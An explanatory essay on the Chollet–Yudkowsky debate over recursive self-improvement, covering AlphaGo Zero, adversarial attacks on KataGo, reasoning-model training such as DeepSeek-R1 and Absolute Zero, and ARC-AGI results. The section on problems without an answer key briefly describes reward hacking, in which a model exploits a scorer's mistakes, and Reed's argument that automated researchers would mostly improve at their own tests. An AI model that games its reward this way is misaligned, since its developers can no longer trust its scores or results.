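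Aaronson's reply and Yudkowsky's are not fully consistent. If Newton's brain was almost the same as everyone else's, then either a small difference in brains produced an enormous difference in results, or his circumstances explain most of the difference. The first explanation would suggest that better brains are very valuable, and the second is close to Chollet's view, but three biographies are too little evidence to choose between them.

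Barak avoided the problem by making an argument that doesn't depend on genius. He expected that an algorithm would soon have an IQ of 300, or whatever the maximum is, and did not think this mattered much. But he also wrote that a simulated population of average people would speed up scientific discovery if it were larger and faster than the real one. This requires no assumption about how achievement rises with IQ. It is consistent with Chollet's view that science is the work of many minds, but all of those minds could be software. Yudkowsky similarly remarked that if a computer system acts coherently, it matters little from outside whether it contains one agent or a hundred. Chollet's contrast between a single mind and a civilization is much sharper for people, who can't be copied or run faster, than it would be for programs.

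### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They try to enclose territory and can capture enemy stones by surrounding them. Earlier versions of DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned by imitating the moves of human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a version that started with random moves and trained without human games.

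AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a tree search. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses the network to look ahead. For each move in training, the search explored 1,600 continuations in about 0.4 seconds, concentrating on the moves that looked best so far. It usually chose the move it had explored most.

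The search generally finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the training method exploits this. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10 per cent, but the search spends 1,200 of its 1,600 continuations on it. Training then pushes the network's figure for that move from 10 per cent towards 75. After the game, training also pushes the network's estimate for each position towards the actual result. Formally, it adjusts the network to reduce

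(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖².

Here *z* is the result of the game (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss) and *v* is the network's estimate of it. The sum runs over the possible moves, where *π* is the share of the search that each move received and *p* is the network's probability for it. The last term discourages extreme values of the network's internal settings, *θ*, and *c* is a small constant. A better network makes the next search stronger, which gives the network better moves to learn from. A new version took over generating the training games only if it won more than 55 per cent of 400 games against the best version so far.

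The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, using 4 of Google's specialized AI chips against the older program's 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest program until then, by 89 games to 11.

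Silver and colleagues rated the programs on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning.

| Program | Trained on human games? | Best-known result | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Beat the European champion Fan Hui, 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4,858 |
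| AlphaGo Zero (40 days) | No | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | No | None | 3,055 |

DeepMind also trained an identical network to imitate human experts, which predicted expert moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. It later discovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and eventually chose new variations of its own over them. It was slow to learn "ladders", long chains of captures that human players learn almost at once.

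### What Yudkowsky used it to refute

Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence against three ideas: that a mind needs a culture to learn from, that the limits of human ability are limits on intelligence in general, and that a single system can't surpass what civilization has achieved.

Human Go players depend on culture. They study centuries of recorded games and grow up losing to stronger players. Yudkowsky doubted that even the most talented person, reinventing the game alone, could win a match against a professional of the lowest rank. AlphaGo Zero learned without game records or teachers. Chollet could rightly reply that culture produced the program, since DeepMind's engineers wrote the learning method and borrowed the network's design from image recognition. But the engineers did not supply the program's knowledge of how to play well. AlphaGo Zero shows that, at least in Go, a program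 can gain expert knowledge without getting it from a culture of experts.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is different from thinking in general. He answered that human civilization also taught itself "by a certain sort of self-play", because it had no aliens to learn from. He saw no strong reason why an "AGI Zero" could not surpass people's understanding of how to reason and do science, as AlphaGo Zero had surpassed their understanding of Go. This was a conjecture in 2017.

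AlphaGo Zero refutes the idea that human limits are limits on intelligence in general. No human, not even von Neumann, could have worked out Go alone in three days and then beaten the world's best players. A pocket calculator was arguably already a counterexample, but AlphaGo Zero is a more telling one because Go depends on judgement about whole positions, and nobody programmed that judgement into it. Anyone who still infers the limits of machines from the limits of geniuses has to explain why the inference works for scientific or engineering ability when it fails for Go.

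Yudkowsky thought Chollet's argument about civilization needed the premise that no single agency can, on its own, get significantly further with a problem than civilization has after a lot of effort. He called this "obviously false", since even Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was a counterexample. People had also put a great deal of thought into Go and recorded it in books before AlphaGo Zero surpassed them.

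So the premise is false for some problems, but Chollet only needs it to be true for one, the design of better AI. AlphaGo Zero improved its own play, but only people improved the method by which it learned. Silver and colleagues found that switching to a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and that merging two separate networks into one added about another 600. AlphaGo Zero didn't design anything, so it doesn't refute Chollet's claim that no brain has designed a greater one.

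Yudkowsky did offer a reason to expect AI design to follow the same pattern as Go. Besides being specialized for programming, a machine could have a larger, faster brain and a direct connection to its software tools. He asked why such a machine wouldn't get more done than human civilization. The question is reasonable, but the evidence for his answer has to come from AI research.

### Kasparov against the world

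Yudkowsky gave another example of one mind outdoing many. In 1999 Kasparov played a single game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They discussed the position in a forum, with four chess masters to guide them, and chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves, and wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. Yudkowsky concluded that it doesn't take a thousand times the processing power of one brain to beat a thousand brains working in parallel. He blamed human speech, which is slow and passes very little information between brains.

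Later games of this kind have been closer. In 2024 the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 players in 29 days, according to Andrew Paul in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*. In 2025 more than 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen to a draw, and TarjeiJS, in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*, quotes him as saying that they had played "very, very sound chess". The pieces behind the pawns started in random positions in that game, which made memorized openings less useful. The crowd also had advisers, according to The Week in Chess' *Magnus vs The World drawn in 33 moves*, so it is hard to know how much credit the voters deserve.

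These games support Yudkowsky's point about coordination. If people combined their abilities efficiently, 50,000 of them should have beaten Kasparov easily. But most of the people who drew with Carlsen would have lost to him on their own, so the crowd gained something from working together. Voting on moves is also a poor model of how a civilization makes progress. A chess team can play only one move at a time, and it discards every other suggestion. In science, one person can prove a theorem while another builds a telescope, and later researchers can use both.

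Kasparov, too, had learned from generations of chess players, just as his opponents had. The game matched one player well trained by that culture against many others, so it can't show what a mind could do without culture. It does suggest that a machine whose parts communicate quickly might need much less total brainpower than the human community it competes with, though nobody has used these games to estimate how much less.

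### Perfect rules and a clear winner

Go is unusually well suited to self-play. The rules determine exactly what position follows from any move, so the program can practise without interacting with the outside world, and every finished game has a definite winner. Silver and colleagues say their approach applies most directly to games like Go, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. They also list what they gave the program: the rules, a scoring method, the grid layout of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. To teach it a different game, someone would have to replace all of these.

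AlphaGo Zero uses the exact rules of Go during play as well as in training, because its search tries out moves and sees precisely where they lead. Much of the program's strength comes from this search. Without it, the network trained for 40 days drops by more than 2,100 Elo points and ends up slightly below AlphaGo Fan.

The rules of Go also explain why training took only three days. AlphaGo Zero needed far more practice than any person could get in a lifetime, and it got that practice by playing about 19 games a second. If each game had been an experiment lasting an hour, running all 4.9 million in a row would have taken about 560 years. Yudkowsky's claim that a machine might need three days of experience where a person needs thirty years therefore relies on fast practice. A program can practice that fast in Go, mathematics and much of programming, where a computer can check the results.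 Fast practice is harder to get in biology, where experiments have to wait for cells to grow, unless someone builds an accurate simulation.

### Amateurs who can beat a superhuman program

Self-play can also leave surprising gaps in what a program learns. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which had learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero. They trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, and let it use KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo.

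The adversary won 97 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level, yet it plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. More search helped only partly. Even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary won 72 per cent of 50 games.

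One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, and also beat it after giving it a nine-stone head start. A human professional given that head start would almost never lose.

The weakness has proved difficult to fix. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and broke all of them with newly trained adversaries.

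- KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training games. A new adversary still won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even with a very large amount of search.
- Tseng and colleagues put KataGo through nine rounds of training against ever newer attackers. Another adversary then beat the result in 81 per cent of games, after using less than 5 per cent as much computing power as the defended program. That attack won only 4 per cent of games when the defender searched eight times as much, but the attacker from the ninth round still won 42 per cent against a far larger search.
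- They built a Go program with a different type of neural network, which lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted attack.

Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the problem. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits has little incentive to explore unusual positions. Neither team attacked AlphaGo Zero, but Wang and colleagues report that other researchers had beaten a copy of its successor, AlphaZero, in 65 per cent of games at a moderate level of search.

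These attacks don't undo AlphaGo Zero's victories, and KataGo is still far stronger than professionals who play normally. They do show that a program whose usual play is superhuman can still play much worse in some positions. KataGo misjudges ring positions that amateurs easily understand, so it hasn't learned everything that people know about Go. This gives some support to Chollet's emphasis on culture, since a community of players with different styles should be less likely to share one blind spot. But professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness until a machine found it. Both teams suggest training Go programs against a varied population of other programs, which would supply some of that diversity without people.

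Blind spots could be a more serious problem for a machine that designs its own successor. In Go, a wrong judgement eventually leads to a lost game, if some opponent reaches the position. A system that judged its own designs, with no opponent or final score, could repeat the same mistake indefinitely.

There are ways to score AI designs, and DeepMind compared its network designs by having them play each other. But researchers have no equivalent of the rules of Go that would predict how well a new design will work before they train it. AlphaGo Zero's short run took three days, so testing 4.9 million alternative designs this way, one after another, would take about 40,000 years. Researchers avoid this by running smaller tests, working in parallel and judging which ideas to try. A machine that surpassed them would have to choose its experiments better or find a way to run them with much less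 computing power.

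## Language models and reasoning models: machines trained on what civilization wrote

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without any human games. The large language models that followed it were far more general, and they learned from as much human writing as their developers could collect. They are therefore a good test of Chollet's third claim, that most human intelligence lies outside the brain.

### Civilization as the inventor

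Chollet applied this claim to AI design. In a passage that the MIRI reply quotes, he wrote that people's ability to design AI does not "reside primarily in our biological brains, but in our external, collective tools". He therefore expected civilization as a whole, rather than any single mind, to build better AI.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar case in a March 2021 New Yorker essay, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". According to Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Chiang argued that an intelligence explosion looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. He attributed recursive self-improvement to human civilization as a whole, not to individuals. *Until Its Time Comes*, a blogger's reply, mostly accepts that point but argues that one mistaken assumption undermines the essay.

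Yudkowsky didn't deny that people depend on their tools, but said that every newborn human has to learn from scratch, whereas software can copy what it has learned. Chollet had written that a superhuman AI in a human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person, and Yudkowsky replied, "It can't eat the Internet?" The question was rhetorical in 2017, but developers have since built machines that come close to doing this.

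### From human text to checked answers

To make a language model, developers first cut a huge collection of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, a neural network reads part of a passage and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the network to reduce a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the next token after "The capital of France is" is "Paris" and the network gave it a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61 (using natural logarithms), compared with 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. To keep the penalty low across billions of passages, the network has to learn grammar, facts, and something about how the steps of a calculation or an argument follow from one another.

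*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained a model called DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day would need more than 100,000 years to read it all. The text included a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of people reasoning step by step. People did not write all of it, though, because some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

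A pretrained model can continue a text, but it may not answer a question helpfully, so developers train it further on good answers. Chollet said on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast in June 2024 that each company building such models typically employed several thousand people full-time, usually for low pay, to write answers, correct them or choose the best of several. Developers can also train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and use its scores to train the first.

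Reasoning models learn from a different signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that a program can check the outcome of many reasoning tasks automatically, so training no longer has to depend on people's preferences. The model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In DeepSeek's version, the model writes 16 answers to each question. Leaving aside a separate reward for correct layout, answer *i* gets a reward *r*ᵢ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its "advantage" is then

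*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of all 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of all 16 rewards).

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution or grade individual steps. But if all 16 answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

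### A record that a machine can copy

Chollet's account of where ability comes from has held up well. The most general AI systems learned from the written record of human thought, and building them took an industry of chip makers, data workers and researchers. Yudkowsky had suggested two ways for a machine to acquire general ability. The ability could be "compressed into a database for initialization", or the machine could teach itself, as his imagined "AGI Zero" would. Developers succeeded with the first, which is also how DeepMind built the original AlphaGo, starting from human games. Language models also learned to program largely from code that people had written, whereas Yudkowsky had imagined a machine specialized for programming in a way that human brains are not.

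Learning from nothing works better in Go because even random moves finish a game and produce a winner, so a program can learn from its first games. A network that writes random tokens almost never answers a question correctly. If it has 100,000 tokens to choose from, its chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is 1 in 10⁵⁰. All its attempts would fail, so every advantage would be zero and the network would have nothing to learn from. Pretraining on human text makes the model good enough that some of its attempts succeed.

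On speed, however, the evidence favours Yudkowsky. Dependence on culture slows children down because they read slowly, forget much of what they read and can't copy what they know to others. A machine can go through a large part of the written record in months, and its developers can then run as many copies as they have computers for. So a mind that depends on thousands of years of culture can learn from it in far less time.

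Once a model has learned from most of the useful text, further progress needs new text, better use of the old text, or another source of experience. A model also doesn't absorb the laboratories, factories and institutions that Chollet included in externalized intelligence, although it can learn a good deal about them.

Chollet himself did not conclude that language models had absorbed civilization's intelligence. On Carroll's podcast, he compared a model to a curved surface fitted through its training examples. The surface can fill in points between the examples but can't go beyond them. Language models, he said, "cannot invent anything", and they seem creative only because nobody has seen everything in their training data. He defined intelligence as the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

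This definition is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay. If intelligence is the ability to deal with new problems, a library contains only the results of intelligence, so most human intelligence can't be stored in civilization's tools. If intelligence includes stored knowledge, as it did in the essay, a machine that has absorbed the library has acquired a large part of it. Chollet could still defend the weaker claim that people can do little advanced thinking without the written record. Language models don't contradict that claim, but it doesn't imply a limit on machines that also have the record.

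### How much "Zero" leaves out

In the same interview, Chollet suggested using a language model to propose a small range of answers and symbolic search, a more traditional kind of programming, to find a correct one in that range. In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the model similarly proposes answers and a checker picks out the good ones. Chollet also said that when algorithms have been truly inventive, it was through open-ended search in a space too large for any programmer to anticipate. By his standard, a reasoning model might go beyond the written record if its search is open enough.

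DeepSeek-R1-Zero was an early test. The "Zero" in its name means that DeepSeek used no human worked solutions in the training after pretraining. That training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and ran for 10,400 steps, during which the model wrote about 5.3 million answers, slightly more than the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in its three-day run. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. When DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each question, the score was 86.7 per cent, far above the average human competitor's.

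The model's answers also became much longer during training. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. It also had weaknesses, such as mixing English and Chinese in one answer. To fix these, DeepSeek trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, partly on examples of readable, conversational reasoning. R1 was much better at following instructions, but its AIME score rose only slightly, to 79.8 per cent. The human-style examples had added very little to the skill in competition mathematics that came from pretraining and practice with checked answers.

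DeepSeek-AI credits both pretraining and reinforcement learning for the result. Pretraining exposed the model to a great deal of human reasoning, which allowed it to produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning then picked out the best of them. R1-Zero therefore learned to reason better during reinforcement learning without imitating worked solutions, but its pretraining data already included enormous numbers of them.

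People had still chosen R1-Zero's questions, but in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) a model wrote its own. The model writes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The same model is then given two of the three and must work out the third. When the program is missing, the model is given several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. The computer checks every answer by running code.

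The model also earns a reward for setting useful tasks. Tasks it always or never solves earn nothing. For any other task, the reward is 1 minus the share of attempts that succeed, so a task it solves one time in eight earns 0.875. This pushes the model towards tasks at the edge of its ability, which get harder as it improves. Zhao and colleagues started it with only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

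The model practised only on code, but it also improved at mathematics. Zhao and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model with about seven billion adjustable settings, or parameters. Average scores on six mathematics tests rose by 10.9 percentage points for the general version and 15.2 for the version specialized in code. On mathematics and coding combined, the specialized version scored higher than similar models trained on thousands of questions chosen by people.

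"Zero data" again leaves out pretraining. When Zhao and colleagues used the same method on Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size from Meta, its average mathematics score rose only from 3.4 to 6.8 per cent, while the Qwen coding model's rose from 23.9 to 39.1. How much a model gains from its own tasks evidently depends on what it has already learned. Larger Qwen coding models also gained more: overall scores rose by 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. This hints that better models may gain more from self-training, but the comparison covers only three models, and none of them designed a successor.

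### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes new reasoning behaviours as arising spontaneously during training, and also describes training as finding and reinforcing reasoning patterns that work. A pattern has to occur at least occasionally before training can reinforce it.

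Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested how much of a reasoning model's ability was already present before reinforcement learning. Their measure, pass@*k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of solving the problem within *k* attempts. If *p* is 1 per cent, the chance of solving it within 256 attempts is about 92 per cent. The invented example below shows how training could improve a model's usual performance while reducing the number of problems it can ever solve.

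| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the untrained ones overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, an untrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

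Lucky guesses could explain such results, so the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. On one set of 25 such problems, the untrained model had solved 24 with sound reasoning at least once. Yue and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on *Absolute Zero*, conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach but doesn't give it new ways to reason. They found that imitating a stronger model could widen the range of problems a model can solve. They leave open whether longer training or better exploration could do more.

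Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain part of the limit with the advantage formula. Under this formula, problems that a model always fails produce no training signal, even though they are the most likely to teach it something new. According to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), successful attempts are especially scarce in subjects and styles of reasoning that are new to the model.

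Cai and colleagues then found a way past the limit. They picked 20 problems that a model could solve only after many attempts or not at all, gave it worked solutions from a teacher model, and then continued with ordinary reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. Across five models, the method raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. The models did need outside help, as Chollet would expect, but they needed very little and got it from another model.

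Even if training only improves a model's odds of success, the improvement can matter a great deal. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99 per cent, it will complete the task 82 per cent of the time. The model can then do work that was previously out of reach, even though it could already do each step some of the time. People also often produce something new by carrying out a long series of familiar steps correctly.

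Competition problems are a poor test of originality because people already know the answers. The models in these experiments also had at most 32 billion parameters, compared with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion, so the results may not apply to the largest systems.

Open problems in mathematics are a better test, since a truly open problem has no written solution. If a language model produces a correct proof of one, that is evidence against the view that such models can't invent anything, but someone has to check the proof first. If it is in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can verify every step, and people need only confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If it is in ordinary prose, experts have to read it, which is slow, and they can miss mistakes. They also need to search the literature, because a supposedly open problem sometimes turns out to have an old solution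 under another name.

### Problems without an answer key

For much of what people do, no program can tell a good answer from a bad one. DeepSeek-AI, for example, found it hard to build a reliable reward for writing. If another model scores the answers, the model being trained can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek therefore used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of training. *SARL* (2026) describes a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. But a well-structured argument can still be wrong, so this only partly replaces checking the answer.

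Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that the lack of a check limits self-improvement much more broadly. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but expects that a data centre full of automated researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would mostly get better at its own tests.

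Reed starts from the premise that nobody gets good at most things without practice. The internet contains programmers' actual work, their code, but for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. There is no comparable archive of what people did, step by step, to close an investment deal or negotiate with an armed group. Reed suggests that training on descriptions alone is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He says that Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes compelling strategy advice for the board game Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

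Reed concludes that systems will have to get this practice by working in the real economy, which is slow and expensive. This resembles Chollet's view that intelligence depends on its surroundings, but Reed gives a more specific reason, the lack of a particular kind of data.

Reed responds to the objection that future systems will learn from much less data by saying that this doesn't help when there is no relevant data at all. Another objection is that a system could practise in simulations. He replies that automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation is accurate if they don't yet understand the task, and that in a market, some of the information doesn't exist until real customers make their choices. As evidence that tests can mislead, he says that human maintainers would reject almost half the submissions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known programming test.

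The third and strongest objection is that a system might leave the data centre without knowing how to do a job and learn it quickly once it arrived, as people do. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could develop such a learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on, which evolution had. But evolution did not test human brains on calculus or company finance, and people can learn both. Yudkowsky wrote similarly in the MIRI reply that human brains work well in many environments for which natural selection never prepared them. A method developed on programming, mathematics and games might also carry over to other work. *Absolute Zero* provides a little evidence for this, since practice on code improved performance in mathematics. But a computer can check the answers in both subjects, so the result doesn't show that such practice would help with negotiation.

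The need for real-world data is also less restrictive than it appears, because AI companies already sell their systems to outside users, whose work can supply some of the missing practice if they agree to share the data. When one copy of a model learns something useful on the job, its developers can in principle use the lesson to train all the others, whereas a human apprentice's experience mostly stays with the apprentice. Real work would still take time, and a six-month business deal provides its lesson only at the end. How much this would slow progress depends on the kind of work, and Reed doesn't try to estimate it.

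His argument is also compatible with very fast progress in programming and any other field where a machine can check its own results. He calls his claim about missing data partly a guess, and he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible. If he is right, machines could far surpass people at building AI and still need years of practice to run a company well.

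## ARC-AGI, the test Chollet built

Two years after the essay, Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) proposed a definition of intelligence and a set of puzzles for testing it in machines. The puzzles, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, are now known as ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, has since released two further versions. AI systems at first failed almost completely at each version, but by November 2026 the best one scored above 95 per cent on all three.

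### Skill divided by knowledge and practice

Chollet's starting point was that developers can make a program skilled at a task by writing their own knowledge into it or by giving it unlimited practice. His example was OpenAI Five, which practised the video game Dota 2 for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. Chollet concluded that even great skill at one known task doesn't show that a machine is intelligent.

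He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills. In simplified form, each task contributes the expected value of

skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience).

Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system starts with, and experience is what it gains from practice. Generalization difficulty reflects how far the test goes beyond the practice cases. It is zero if the simplest program that fits the practice cases also handles the test. The full definition weights each task by its value and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

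Suppose two systems each start with 20 units of knowledge and reach the same skill at a task. If the first needs 30 units of practice and the second needs 480, their totals are 50 and 500, and the first is ten times as intelligent at that task. By this measure, AlphaGo Zero was enormously skilled but much less intelligent than its results suggest, because it needed millions of practice games.

An intelligence explosion might not require much intelligence in this sense, though, because a machine that learns inefficiently could still learn to design AI with enough practice. Efficiency matters more when practice is scarce or the problems are new, as they often are in research.

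The 2017 essay had denied that general intelligence exists, but in 2019 Chollet wrote that it is "not a binary property" but a spectrum. A system's place on it depends on how many kinds of task the system can learn and how efficiently. He also acknowledged that the practical problems in our universe don't fit the assumptions of the no-free-lunch theorem. He saw no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper limit, and wrote that people might build systems that learn more efficiently than they do, or over a wider range.

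He still held that intelligence is always relative to a range of tasks. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb at finding the longest route. He compared the mind to the body, which evolved for the savannah and can climb Everest but can't survive on Venus.

The formula also departs from the 2017 essay, in which Chollet said that most human intelligence sits in books, tools and institutions. The formula treats whatever a system learns from them as prior knowledge or experience, so a system that needs more of it to reach a given skill counts as less intelligent. Chollet didn't claim that his definition was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts efficient learning as one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence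 is only that.

### Rules hidden in coloured grids

An ARC puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the first grid contains several small shapes, some more than once, and the answer is the shape that appears most often, though the test-taker isn't told to count. The answer must have the right grid size and the right colour in every cell, and the original rules allowed three attempts.

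Chollet tried to make the puzzles depend only on knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as small numbers, basic geometry, and the ideas that objects hold together and that agents have goals. The puzzles contain no words and no pictures of real things. He kept 200 of the 1,000 puzzles private so that developers couldn't solve them and write the answers into their programs.

An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, so it doesn't measure everything in the formula. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits how much a system can practice on it but not how much a language model has learned beforehand. Chollet said in his 2019 guidelines that systems with more built-in knowledge than people shouldn't take such a test, and language models plainly have more. That knowledge hardly helped them at first, which made their early failures more striking, but it also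 makes their later successes harder to interpret.

Chollet himself listed several weaknesses in ARC. Nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted performance on other tasks, and the puzzles might have shortcuts that required no intelligence. He compared his hopes for ARC with those of the psychologist Allen Newell, who in 1973 had expected work on chess to lead to broader abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) similarly warns that the test may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

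### Language models fail, and o3 succeeds

Two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The language model GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. Simple programs that tried many possible rules had already reached up to 50 per cent. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that even the much larger GPT-4.5 reached only about 10 per cent, which Chollet took as evidence that developers had confused memorized skill with intelligence.

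On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for a reasoning model called o3, which scored 75.7 per cent on 100 unpublished puzzles with 6 attempts at each, and 87.5 per cent with 1,024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which Chollet wrote, later put the cost at about $26 per puzzle for the first result and $4,560 for the second, compared with about $5 to pay a person.

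Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and said that o3 could adapt to tasks it had never seen. In his view, earlier models had retrieved small learned programs and applied them, whereas o3 could combine them into a new program for each puzzle. He guessed that it did this by searching through many possible chains of reasoning, guided by a language model. He also wrote that the result "proves that architecture is everything", since more computing power would not have got GPT-4 to the same score.

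Chollet did not think o3 was an artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it still failed some very easy puzzles. OpenAI had also trained it on three quarters of the public training puzzles. The 2019 rules allowed this, and the test puzzles were different, but ARC Prize hadn't tested a version without that training, so it didn't know how much the training had helped.

The high cost doesn't count against o3 under Chollet's formula, which measures information and ignores computing power, because a thousand attempts at a puzzle use the same three examples as six attempts. Chollet had mentioned computing efficiency in 2019 as something else worth measuring, and after o3, ARC Prize required every reported score to include the cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

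### Harder puzzles, then games without instructions

ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format, but its designers chose puzzles that people could solve and that were harder for AI systems. Between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and at least two solved it. The common claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 therefore applies to people collectively, and a typical person would score lower.

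Chollet had predicted that o3 might score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which differed from the one tested in December, scored about 3 per cent. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, treated this as evidence that AGI was not very near, because progress on problems that are easy for people seemed slow or non-existent.

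That part of the argument didn't last long. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition, which limited computing power, scored 24 per cent in November at $0.20 per puzzle. AI companies' models reached 40 to 50 per cent by December. In July 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-5.6 at 92.5 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 90.4 per cent.

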